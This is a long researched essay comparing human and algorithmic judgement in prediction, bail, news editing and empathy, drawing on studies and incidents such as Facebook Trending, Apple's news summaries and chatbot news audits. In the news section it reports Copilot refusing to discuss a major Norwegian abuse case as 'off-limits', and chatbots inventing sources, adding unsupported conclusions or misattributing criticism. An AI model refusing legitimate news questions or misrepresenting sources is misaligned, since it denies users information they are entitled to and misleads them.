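But few exceptions are as clear as a broken leg. In a 1989 article, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. Suppose a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert overrules it in ten. If the expert corrects three mistakes but replaces seven right answers with wrong ones, the score drops to 76, though the expert will remember the three corrections.

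William Grove and colleagues confirmed Meehl's finding on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine and psychology. Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. The gap remained when the experts were experienced. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, though one might expect interviews to reveal exceptional facts, such as a broken leg, that a formula would miss.

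The formulas can be simple. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes showed that putting the relevant measurements on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights was often enough. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes in three of his examples, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights |
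|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Grades of graduate students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 |

The formula beats people partly because it treats the same evidence the same way every time. But Dawes stressed that people had to choose what to measure and know whether higher values were good or bad. The formula for Oregon used grades, test scores and the quality of the student's previous college, but it could not have determined that these were relevant.

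All these results concern predictions with a recorded outcome, mostly in cases resembling earlier ones. They show that experts overestimate their ability to combine evidence and to spot exceptions. The question of whether the memorial truck may stay in the park has no outcome to predict, so these results don't show that a formula could decide it.

### Bail and noise

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied a more consequential decision in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Judges in New York City decide whether a defendant should await trial at home or in jail, and state law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk, using records of more than 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013.

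Such comparisons are difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. The researchers got round this by using the fact that some judges were stricter than others, though all received similar mixes of cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and used the algorithm to select which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They knew how all these defendants had behaved, so they could compare the algorithm's selections with the stricter judges' decisions.

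"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that using an algorithm to make bail decisions could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released did not return to court. A model that predicted what judges would normally decide from the case file also did better than the judges. So when judges departed from their usual practice, perhaps because of something they saw in the courtroom, they made worse decisions on average.

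These figures come from a simulation, not a trial of the algorithm in court. Judges may also have had aims that the algorithm ignored. The researchers checked some of these, including racial fairness, and found that the algorithm could reduce failures to appear and racial disparities in jailing at the same time.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected evidence that professionals disagree far more than they realise. They define *noise* as unwanted variability in judgements that ought to be the same. Executives at an insurance company expected two of their underwriters to set premiums about 10% apart for the same customer. The typical difference was 55%, which is the gap between a premium of $9,500 and one of $16,700. In an older study they describe, 208 federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, and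 two judges picked at random differed by about three and a half years.

A fixed formula has no noise, because it gives identical answers to identical cases. Chatbots are noisier, as Full Fact's daily test showed when their answers changed.

### Deciding differently

Evidence of this kind supports the argument that machines should make decisions because people make them so badly. Solove and Matsumi call this the "Awful Human Argument" in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024). They reply that a machine makes a different decision, rather than making the same one better, because it works from what people can count.

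University admissions are one of their examples. An admissions office could be perfectly consistent by using only grades and test scores, but it may also want a varied class, and sometimes to make an exception for an applicant with an unusual history. In criminal sentencing, an algorithm can estimate whether someone will reoffend, but the estimate does not determine how much that risk should count against mercy or the seriousness of the crime. There is no correct sentence to compare the result with. The risk is also not fixed, since what happens in prison affects it.

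This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that accurate prediction settles such decisions, but a less convincing defence of human judges. Solove and Matsumi suggest that inconsistent decisions may reflect society's mixed feelings about an issue, but a defendant who gets three extra years because of which judge heard the case is unlikely to accept that as a good reason. They also claim that machines cannot currently weigh competing values and might never be able to. Most of their examples, however, are scoring tools, such as one that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Language models can at least write an argument that weighs mercy against risk, so researchers can now test whether they do it well.

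### Whoever frames the question

Coan and Surden (2024) ran a small test of this sort in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*. They asked ChatGPT and Claude whether the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private houses, would stop a state governor from moving into someone's home. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude answered yes, because the amendment protects homes from government intrusion. As in the disagreement about the truck, one answer followed the rule's wording and the other its purpose.

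Coan and Surden then asked both models to decide two recent Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on affirmative action in university admissions. Without further instructions, both models followed precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When they were told to follow originalism, the doctrine that the Constitution keeps its original meaning, both reversed their decisions. Both also changed their answers when they received standard counterarguments.

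Coan and Surden conclude that when AI is used in a decision, moral and political judgement shifts to whoever chooses the model, words the question and picks the method of interpretation, rather than disappearing. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment". Their test was simple and used models from 2024. Later models may change their answers less readily when given counterarguments, but that would not affect the main claim, because someone would still have to choose between originalism and other methods of interpretation.

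Simpler systems also depend on human judgement. People chose the measurements for Dawes's formulas, and people decided that returning to court was what mattered for the bail algorithm. Someone at MSN decided that software could attach polls to news articles, including reports of deaths. That decision was a judgement about the James story, even if nobody at Microsoft had read it.

"Conservation" is a little misleading, because the judgement changes when it moves. A judge who decides a thousand cases can respond to something unexpected in any of them, while a person who writes one instruction for all of them has to decide before seeing them. This is what Hart meant by settling questions in the dark. A capable model might fill some of the gaps in the instruction sensibly, but it would then be exercising the discretion that its user hoped to avoid.

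### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Human and machine errors are also distributed differently. Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 concern children who divide their week between two homes. The agency's officers often misunderstand these cases. Its program gets all 100 wrong because its designers did not think of them, but it does better than the officers on ordinary claims.

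| | Officers' errors | Program's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 ordinary claims | 495 (5%) | 198 (2%) |
| 100 two-home claims | 30 (30%) | 100 (100%) |
| All claims | 525 | 298 |

The program makes far fewer mistakes, and a director who looks only at the total will prefer it. But no family with two homes can get a correct decision from it, and running it again would change nothing. A family dealing with officers can ask for a second opinion. If the two officers make their mistakes independently, the chance that both get a two-home family's claim wrong is only 9%.

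Solove and Matsumi also think inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias, because an algorithm can apply the same prejudice to everyone at once. Suppose ten employers each have a 50% chance of rejecting an applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand, but if they all use the same program, it is one in two.

The usual measure of error does not show this difference. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use a standard formula in which the average squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. The result is 9 if judges' sentences are right on average but typically miss by three years in either direction, and it is also 9 if a program makes every sentence three years too long. But under the judges some people serve too long and others too little, while under the program everyone serves too long.

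People do not always err independently either. Editors trained in the same newsroom, for example, share assumptions. And programs from different companies may make different mistakes, as the two answers about the governor suggest. But many products use the same few language models, so agencies or employers that think they are getting separate opinions may be getting the same one.

A repeated error is easier to correct once someone has found it. If the agency changes one line of its program, every later family with two homes gets the right decision, whereas some officers would keep making the mistake after retraining. Finding the error can take a long time, because each family sees only its own refusal and may assume it was an isolated mistake.

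## Editorial discretion

Much of an editor's work has no right answer, whereas a benefits claim usually has one, even when the officers and the program both miss it. *Editorial discretion* is the power to choose whether, when and how to publish something, and what to place beside it, within the limits of truth and law. Two competent editors given the same ten accurate stories may lead with different ones without either making a mistake.

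In 1950 the American researcher David Manning White published a study of a wire editor at a small Midwestern newspaper, whom he called "Mr. Gates". The editor used about a tenth of what the news agencies sent him in a week and wrote down why he rejected the rest. Often he had no space or the story had arrived too late. He rejected other stories for personal reasons, which people who defend human discretion seldom have in mind. For example, he did not care for stories about suicide.

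### Accuracy, house rules and clicks

An editor who publishes an invented story has made a false statement, however well she placed it on the page. Her newspaper's rules also limit her choices. If they ban naming children in custody cases, she is only following the rules when she leaves out a child's name. She uses discretion when the rules allow several choices, or when she decides that a rule should be set aside.

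An algorithm can be good at choosing the story that will attract the most clicks, but that is a different task from exercising editorial discretion. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment at a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month. Some readers saw a homepage arranged by editors, while others saw a version in which an algorithm filled one of four slots according to the reader's preferences. The editors attracted more clicks when there was little data on where a reader clicked, and additional data helped the algorithm less and less. But an editor may give the slot to a dull, important story about the budget even though she expects to lose clicks, and judging her by clicks would treat that decision as a failure.

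Editors' choices follow patterns that software can learn. *NewsHomepages* (2025) inferred editors' priorities from where stories appeared on homepages, and found that these were more than preferences for certain topics. A later version, *Spatial Layouts in News Homepages Capture Human Preferences* (2025), reports surprising agreement between outlets across the political spectrum. The researchers also used models trained on seven homepages to rank San Francisco's city policies by newsworthiness. Some of the newsworthiness models performed impressively, but many did not.

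### The poll, one decision at a time

An editor handling the report of Lilie James's death would have had to make several decisions before a poll could appear beside it, including whether the story should carry any interactive feature. A ban on polls beside reports of deaths would have been enough here, and software could apply it by searching articles for words such as "death" and "police".

Another decision was what to ask readers while police were still investigating. Newsrooms already have rules about this, because guesses about a death can hurt relatives and may prejudice a trial. A ban on asking readers to guess the outcome of an investigation would have stopped the James poll too. It would be harder to automate than a list of words, because software would have to recognise when a question invites such a guess. A language model could probably have done that in 2023 if someone had prompted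 it to.

The editor would also have thought about who might read the page, such as James's family, pupils at the school where she worked, and people who had lost someone to suicide. No list of readers fits every story, and a rule that software must "consider who might be hurt" would only restate the decision to be made.

Either of the first two rules would have prevented the poll, so it is weak evidence that automated systems cannot avoid such mistakes. A harder case would be software that obeyed both rules but placed a list of the weekend's best beaches beside a report of a drowning. The list contains no question about the death, and both items might be accurate and suitable on their own. An editor would notice the problem when she saw them together. She could then write a rule against placing beach guides beside reports of drownings, but it would not cover other unsuitable pairings.

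### Facebook dismisses its editors

A change at Facebook in 2016 came close to a natural experiment. The site's Trending feature showed users a short list of news topics. Software proposed the topics, and a team of contractors chose among them and wrote descriptions. In May, Gizmodo reported a former contractor's claim that colleagues had kept conservative stories off the list. Facebook denied systematic bias, but on 26 August it dismissed the team, which had 15 to 18 members according to Quartz, and gave the software a larger role.

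Within three days, Trending was promoting a false report that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook still had staff checking that each topic concerned a real event, and it said the Kelly story had passed because enough articles mentioned it. The remaining staff were counting articles, and nobody was responsible for judging whether the source was reliable or the story deserved to be promoted.

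The Washington Post then monitored the list for about three weeks and found five plainly fake stories and three seriously inaccurate ones. Nobody had made the same count while the contractors were in charge, and the presidential election was producing a lot of fabricated news, so the staffing change may not explain all of these errors. Still, the failure came very quickly, and the contractors had done the task that was now missing. Facebook closed Trending in 2018, so nobody learned whether better software would eventually have been able to do that task.

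### The napalm photograph

Less than two weeks after the dismissals, Facebook was criticized for applying a rule too strictly. The Norwegian writer Tom Egeland had posted the 1972 Associated Press photograph of Phan Thi Kim Phuc, a nine-year-old girl running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it under its ban on child nudity, and also removed it from the page of the newspaper Aftenposten, whose editor, Espen Egil Hansen, protested in a front-page letter to Mark Zuckerberg. When the prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted the photograph, Facebook deleted her post as well.

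The company first said it was difficult to allow a photograph of a naked child in one case and not in others. On 9 September it gave in and restored the picture, citing its "status as an iconic image of historical importance".

Facebook had already decided that its rule should apply to this photograph, though the removal looks like a machine's mistake. Two former employees told Reuters that the company had used the photograph in training sessions for its reviewers, as an example of something to remove. The reviewers were people without discretion, and software with the same instructions would also have removed it.

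Facebook limited its reviewers' discretion because if thousands of them made their own exceptions for pictures of naked children, some would make terrible ones. This meant that only senior people could correct a bad decision, and they did so after a national newspaper and a prime minister had complained. Someone with an equally valuable but less famous photograph would have had little chance of getting the decision reversed.

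### Apple rewrites the headlines

Many people read only the alert for a news story, so its wording is one of an editor's more important choices. In late 2024 Apple's software began making that choice for news publishers by combining several notifications from a news app into one short summary, which appeared under the app's name.

In December 2024 the BBC complained that one of Apple's summaries contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Another summary, of alerts from The New York Times, read "Netanyahu arrested" when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. In January the BBC's name appeared above a claim that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, before he had played the final. Apple at first promised clearer labels, then announced on 16 January 2025 that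 it was suspending summaries for news and entertainment apps.

Apple brought the summaries back in its September 2025 iPhone software. Users now had to turn them on for news apps, and Apple warned that summarising might change a headline's meaning, in effect asking readers to do the checking. Apple did not publish an error rate for either version, so the return is not evidence that the rate had fallen.

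A more accurate model would have prevented all three false alerts, but it would not have settled whether Apple should rewrite the BBC's headlines and publish the results under the BBC's name. An editor may leave a detail out of an alert on purpose, for example because relatives have not yet heard of a death, and even a perfectly accurate summary of the article could restore that detail.

### What chatbots select and how they present it

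Every morning in September 2025, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Quebec that day, in order of importance, with a summary and a source for each. He recorded 839 responses, according to J-Source's republished account, *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*. Only 37% came with a complete, genuine link, and 18% relied on something other than a news outlet, such as a government site or lobby group. Gemini cited a nonexistent outlet, fake-example.ca, as its source for a bus drivers' strike.

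Roy graded the chatbots' sources and accuracy but not their choice of stories, which would have required editors to draw up their own lists each morning. But he did find a problem with presentation. In 111 stories, the chatbots added conclusions that their sources did not support. When Quebec City's Pierre-Laporte Bridge needed $2.3 million of emergency work, Grok wrote that this highlighted the difficulty of maintaining critical infrastructure, while ChatGPT described a conflict between budgets, planning and public safety. Neither conclusion is false, but both chatbots were telling readers what the story is about, which is usually an editor's decision.

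In another case, ChatGPT wrote that an accident north of Quebec City had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas". The article it cited mentioned no such debate, and Roy knew of none. Human reporters also write sentences like this, though Roy did not count how often. But a chatbot can add them to thousands of stories a day, and readers may come to believe in debates that do not exist.

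*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) lists more faults of this sort from the BBC and EBU's tests of four assistants, with separate categories for journalistic ethics, tone and overconfidence. The ethics example is ChatGPT's answer about the charges against Gjert Ingebrigtsen, a Norwegian athletics coach. The answer named a victim whom Norwegian outlets had generally left unnamed because the victim was young. The name may well have been correct, which would have made the disclosure more harmful.

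Norway's public broadcaster also recorded a case of too much caution. Copilot refused to discuss a doctor accused of abusing patients in the small town of Frosta, one of the country's biggest stories of the past year, because the subject was "off-limits". Greater caution would have helped with the Ingebrigtsen question but not with the Frosta one, so an editor has to recognise when caution is needed.

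The example of bad tone is Gemini's answer to a question about why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. They had spent more than nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini called this "a misconception" and listed "possible reasons for your confusion", including science fiction films. The reply would have been condescending even if it had been accurate.

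The toolkit illustrates overconfidence with ChatGPT's statement that Marine Le Pen's situation was "a turning point in French politics". Many columnists would write that, but their readers would know whose opinion it was. ChatGPT also called Donald Trump's method of setting tariffs "simplistic" and "flawed" and attributed this criticism to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Yezza and colleagues chose these answers as illustrations, so the answers do not show how common such faults are.

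### Models and editors on the same stories

A fairer test gives models and journalists the same material. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on a narrow subject, the use of generative AI in newsrooms. Three of the researchers rated 75 possible story leads for newsworthiness from 1 to 5, and five OpenAI models rated the leads they had found. The models came within one point of the average human score 72% to 92% of the time but matched it exactly only 14% to 46%.

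Scoring within one point is easy on a five-point scale, since always answering 3 achieves it for every score from 2 to 4. Measured by squared error, all five models did worse than a program that gave every lead the average human score, partly because they rated leads too highly. But the human raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was at most 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so no model could have matched them all.

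Hagar and colleagues then ran the system for a week on new articles, using a model that had come within one point 86% of the time in the first test. When a reporter on the team checked a sample of 20 leads, that figure fell to 47%. The model gave too little weight to practical effects compared with technical novelty, and it rated vague ideas too highly that the reporter would not have pursued. It also found three good leads that were new to the reporter, and each run cost about 15 cents. The system can usefully help a reporter who makes the final choice, but these results are a poor basis for letting software make it.

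At the EBU, Mel and Noir got more encouraging results in *Public Service Algorithm* (2025). They asked 27 editors and eight models to score 30 articles for depth of analysis, diversity, relevance across borders and attention to the future. The two best models picked four of the editors' top five articles, and the weakest picked two. (The paper gives the best overlap as 75%, which is impossible with five articles.) A random choice of five articles would include, on average, fewer than one of the editors' top five.

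The editors' scores varied widely. On diversity, one editor's average was 0.18 and another's was 3.2. The best models might therefore have matched the panel's top five better than a single editor would have, but Mel and Noir do not report that comparison. The task was also easier than running a front page. Senior editors had already chosen the four values and the researchers had written detailed instructions for applying them, so the models only had to recognise articles that fitted.

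Outside such tests, models may bring preferences that nobody asked for. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models, told to act as experienced news editors, chose which of three articles on the same topic to publish, with each source's name visible. The paper argues that hidden preferences for particular sources steer what models produce. Nick Hagar described a related weakness to Columbia Journalism Review, saying that a model cannot really tell how expert or credible its sources are and "flattens everything into just one equal plane". A model could have both faults if it favoured certain outlets for reasons largely unrelated to their credibility.

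Chatbots already select news for a large audience. According to *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025), people exchange more than 2.5 billion messages a day with ChatGPT, and between 1.3% and 5% of all queries to language models seek news. If those shares hold for ChatGPT, it handles roughly 30 to 125 million news queries a day. Human editors are not a neutral standard for judging how chatbots select news. *News Judgments of AI* (2025) tests models as assignment editors deciding which missing people to cover, a task chosen partly because human bias in such coverage is well documented.

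### Predicting what people find appropriate

In The Citizen's *Human judgment in a machine world*, Angel Navuri, who runs advertising at the Tanzanian newspaper's publisher, writes that an algorithm can identify what is trending but cannot decide whether publishing it serves the public interest. She sees this as a limit of automated judgement, because such decisions need lived experience and cultural understanding, which come from human interaction, "not datasets".

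Part of that claim can be tested. For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They had ratings from 555 Americans, who each scored 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked language models to predict the average score for every scenario.

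GPT-4.5 missed the average by 0.68 points on a typical scenario, closer than any of the 555 people came. When the researchers rounded its predictions to whole numbers, as people had to answer, it still beat 553 of them. On the same rounded basis, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96% to 99% of the participants. So models can learn a great deal about manners from text, without firsthand experience of social situations.

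The comparison was not quite fair to the human participants, because they gave their own opinions while the models had to predict the average. Someone who thinks swearing in a bar is perfectly fine, but knows that most people mind a little, would answer 9 and lose points for it. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take their society's standard to be. That is plausible, but the way to settle it is to ask participants to predict the average too, as the researchers suggest for future work.

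Some of the models' mistakes suggest what they lack. People rated reading in church about 6.5, perhaps because they thought of hymns and prayers. GPT-4.5 rated it 2.7, and Claude rated it lower still. All four models rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable, though mumbling is the considerate way to talk during a film.

The models also tended to be wrong about the same scenarios. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 would mean no relationship. Shared errors make it less effective for a publisher to have one company's model check another's work. If each model misses 10% of tasteless items, both will miss 1% of them when their errors are independent, but 5.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

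An editor also needs to know more than the average opinion, because an item that most readers find acceptable might devastate the few people it concerns. The study covered only familiar situations in one country, but its results make it very likely that a recent model could have predicted readers' dislike of the James poll. Someone would still have had to ask for that prediction before publication and arrange for a bad score to stop the poll.

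### Does discretion need a chooser?

A model that predicts disapproval perfectly may still not be exercising discretion. An editor has many choices that are both truthful and legal, and chooses between them according to a purpose, such as informing voters or sparing a family distress. Software has a goal that its owners set and patterns from its training data, but no purposes of its own. On this argument, its selections carry out someone else's discretion or involve no discretion at all.

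One objection is that human editors also serve other people's purposes. Mr. Gates did not own his newspaper, but he could have disagreed with its owner about what the paper was for, as Hansen did with Facebook when he rejected its rule. Copilot's refusal to discuss the Frosta case was different, because the toolkit attributes such refusals to restrictions the provider has added.

Mr. Gates could also say why he had rejected a story. Language models can produce reasons too, and Mel and Noir had theirs write a rationale before each score. It is much harder to establish whether that rationale describes what actually determined the score. People also give unreliable accounts of their own motives, but colleagues can argue with an editor about her reasons and expect her to choose differently next time.

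If the argument is right, the limit is normative and would not make a machine's front page any worse to read. James's family would have been spared the poll if either an editor or a program had decided against it. The argument matters to people who care who made the choice, a question that reached the US Supreme Court in 2024.

### Justice Barrett's question

*Moody v. NetChoice* concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could moderate what users post. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared platforms to newspapers. She reasoned that a company that selects and arranges other people's speech by its own standards is expressing something, and that the First Amendment protects that expression. She did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts.

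Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed but raised a difficulty. If people decide to exclude posts that support some position and build an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. But the owners might instead "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it simply to remove hateful content. Barrett left open whether any person has chosen to exclude a particular message when a language model determines what counts as hateful. Justice Samuel Alito had a similar doubt, because even the people who build such systems may not understand their decisions.

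On one view, a publisher exercises editorial discretion by choosing a tool and its instructions. A newspaper owner who tells an assistant to throw out hateful letters has taken a position without reading any of them. This fits Coan and Surden's view that judgement moves to whoever sets up the system. The decisions that mattered at Facebook and Apple were also of this kind, since people chose to hand a task to software and later took it back.

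Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) offer some experimental support in *Robo-Reporters*. They built four news-gathering agents with the same language model and tools but different designs, and gave each the same 50 reporting tasks. One design worked through fixed stages, for example, while another divided the job between a "researcher", a "writer" and an "editor". The designs differed in how long they took and how well they documented their sources and methods. Kraishan and colleagues conclude that design is itself a level of *gatekeeping*, the term researchers since White have used for the selection of news.

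Their evidence on the quality of the results is weaker. The three-part team scored highest for accuracy, at 85%, against 71% for the lowest-scoring design, but with only one attempt per task, the differences could be due to chance. One agent rejected 72% of the sources it found, which the researchers liken to human gatekeeping. Mr. Gates rejected about 90% of his, but neither rate shows whether the sources were rejected for good reasons.

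The view that choosing the tool is the editorial act overlooks how little the owner's instructions may decide. An owner who writes thirty pages on what counts as hateful has made most of the choices in advance, but one who supplies only the word "hateful" leaves them to the model and accepts any preferences it acquired from a supplier the owner has never questioned. In the newspaper example, a human assistant makes expressive choices of her own. The comparison assumes an answer to Barrett's question, which was whether anyone makes such choices when the assistant is a machine.

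Microsoft exercised discretion, though carelessly, when it decided to automate its polls. But as far as anyone knows, no person chose to ask readers how Lilie James had died. Microsoft later disowned the poll, so the question did not express the company's view of what belonged beside the story.

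## Empathy

A common explanation for the poll about Lilie James's death is that software has no feelings, so it could not recoil from a cruel question. If callous errors come from a lack of feeling, making systems more accurate will not get rid of them. But "empathy" covers several abilities that do not always occur together, and an editor may not need all of them to reject a poll.

### Knowing, feeling and caring

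*Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person feels or would feel. *Affective empathy* is feeling something in response to another person's feeling, such as a pang when a stranger cries. *Concern* is wanting things to go well for someone for their own sake. A nurse giving an injection may know that it hurts and want the patient to recover, yet feel no pang. A con artist may understand how a lonely widow feels and use that understanding to rob her.

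People can also have one of these abilities and not use it. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched films of hands caressing, hurting or rejecting one another. Brain regions that respond when a person is touched or hurt were less active in the offenders. But when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, the difference became much smaller.

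The argument from empathy to the limit view has four steps:

1. Callous errors happen because whatever chose the output felt nothing for the people it would hurt.
2. Automated systems do not feel.
3. Further development will not give them feelings.
4. Callous errors will therefore persist.

Hardly anyone thinks the software behind MSN's polls had feelings, though philosophers disagree about whether some future machine could. The weak step in the argument is the assumption that only feeling can prevent callous errors. If something else can prevent them, they could disappear even if machines never feel anything.

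### What it would have taken to reject the poll

A person or system had to predict that the question would distress James's family and treat that distress as a reason not to publish the poll. Judging by Strimling and colleagues' study, recent language models could probably make that prediction, but a system built to maximise responses might publish the poll anyway.

A good editor who expects an item to hurt the people in a story takes that into account out of concern for them. Software can do so by following a rule, such as blocking any item that a model expects to hurt them. A program that follows this rule does not care about the family, but it would still have spared them the poll.

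Affective empathy was not strictly necessary either. An editor handling her tenth report of a death that week may feel very little and still reject the poll. But feeling has one practical advantage, which is that it arises unprompted. She may wince at the words "murder, accident or suicide" before she thinks to check anything, whereas software makes only the checks someone has built into it.

The obvious substitute for an editor's empathy is to have a model check everything. Suppose a site generates 10,000 polls, ten of which would hurt somebody. If a model catches nine of those ten and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, the site loses about 200 harmless polls and publishes one hurtful one. Losing the 200 would hardly matter. It is harder to know whether a model asked something as general as "Could this hurt anyone?" would catch as many unforeseen cases as an editor who winces at a hurtful page.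 To find out, researchers would have to give editors and models the same mixture of pages without telling either what to look for.

An editor's empathy also can't prevent a hurtful page if no editor sees it. In December 2014, Facebook's Year in Review feature showed the web designer Eric Meyer a picture of his daughter Rebecca, who had died that year aged six, surrounded by drawings of people dancing at a party. Meyer called this "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty". The feature's designers were presumably as capable of feeling as anyone, but they had imagined users who had enjoyed their year, and none of them looked at Meyer's page before he did. He suggested asking people whether they wanted to see such a page before putting a picture on it. The designers would have needed to imagine only once that some users might not, and the software could then have asked everyone without understanding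 grief.

### The case against empathic machines

*In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI* (2021), by the philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern, argues for a permanent limit in medicine. They think that a doctor's emotional response to a patient guides her attention, so that she notices and asks about worries the patient has not voiced. Patients who sense this response are more willing to confide in her. A machine could identify the patient's emotion, but it could not respond with an emotion of its own, and one that pretended to would deceive a vulnerable person.

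This argument combines two claims. The first is that feeling helps doctors find things out, which researchers can test by comparing what doctors and machines learn from similar patients. The second is that patients should have a carer who really feels something, which no test of a machine's skill could refute.

The psychologist Anat Perry argues in *AI Will Never Convey the Essence of Human Empathy* (2023) that because people have limited time and emotional energy, someone who listens to a friend's troubles has chosen to give that friend some of both. The friend values this choice as well as the words. A program that can give the same attention to a million people at once has not made such a choice, however good its words are.

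Harnby (2026) applies similar reasoning to editing in *Are you writing for humans?*, arguing that editors are valuable because they feel real emotion, which informs their judgements. She says a human editor feels "the sting of a slur" and can tell whether a passage on grief will comfort its readers. She also lists what she has at stake when she edits, including pride, reputation, income and conscience, whereas an AI system loses nothing if it spoils a text.

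Harnby is an editor defending the hiring of editors, so she has an interest in this conclusion, which also combines several things that can exist separately. Reputation and income give an editor reasons to do good work even for a client she dislikes. Conscience is closer to concern, but neither it nor self-interest is the same as being hurt by a slur. Harnby also allows that writers may one day be unable to tell a machine's edits from a person's. Her claim that good editing needs emotion would then be hard to maintain, though a writer might still prefer an editor who cared about the book.

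### Empathy as a bad guide

In *In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024), Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom examine what a machine's expressions of empathy do for people, leaving aside whether it can really empathise. They point out that human empathy is tiring, that carers burn out, and that people empathise more easily with those who resemble them. A program can respond equally patiently to everyone at any hour. They also warn that a program could express sympathy with whatever its user says, including things a friend would challenge.

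Bloom had already attacked affective empathy as a moral guide in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares it to a spotlight, which shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark. Empathy favours people who are attractive, nearby or similar to ourselves, and it is insensitive to how many people are affected. Bloom prefers concern guided by reasoning, which he calls rational compassion.

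One experiment he discusses, by Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995), shows the problem. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment that would make her life more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the treatment more. About a third of those told to listen objectively moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt. Participants heard no interviews with the other children, whose feelings were just as real.

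An editor who thinks only of a grieving family may likewise hold back a report that would help the public understand violence against women. She needs to know how the family will feel and to want to spare them, but also to remember readers and possible victims she has not met. Bloom's argument therefore weakens the claim that good decisions require affective empathy, but they still require concern.

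### Three experiments and what they measured

Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five tests of emotional intelligence that psychologists use on people. One question concerns a man whose colleague has stolen his idea and is being praised for it. The recommended response is to talk to his superior, rather than argue with the colleague, resent him in silence or steal an idea back. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult as the originals for the 467 people who took part.

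These tests show that the models could recognise how people were likely to feel and which response experts recommend. But each question makes clear that somebody's feelings are at issue and lists the possible answers, whereas a program attaching polls to thousands of articles gets neither kind of help.

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments in which 556 participants read accounts of someone's good or bad experience, along with replies by humans and by AI. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when trained crisis-line responders had written the human ones. They still did so when they knew which replies came from AI. But they were judging replies to someone else's experience, and each human responder had to show compassion in a single written message. Crisis responders normally hold conversations, in which they can ask questions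 and notice that someone is in danger.

In nine studies by Matan Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025), 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers labelled some as human while keeping the wording constant. People found a reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, when they thought a person had written it. Their ratings fell if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care, which fits Perry's theory that people value being cared for by someone.

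Inzlicht and Perry each worked on the experiment that favours their own side, but the results are compatible. A machine can write a more compassionate message than a person, and that message can comfort its reader less once the reader knows a machine wrote it.

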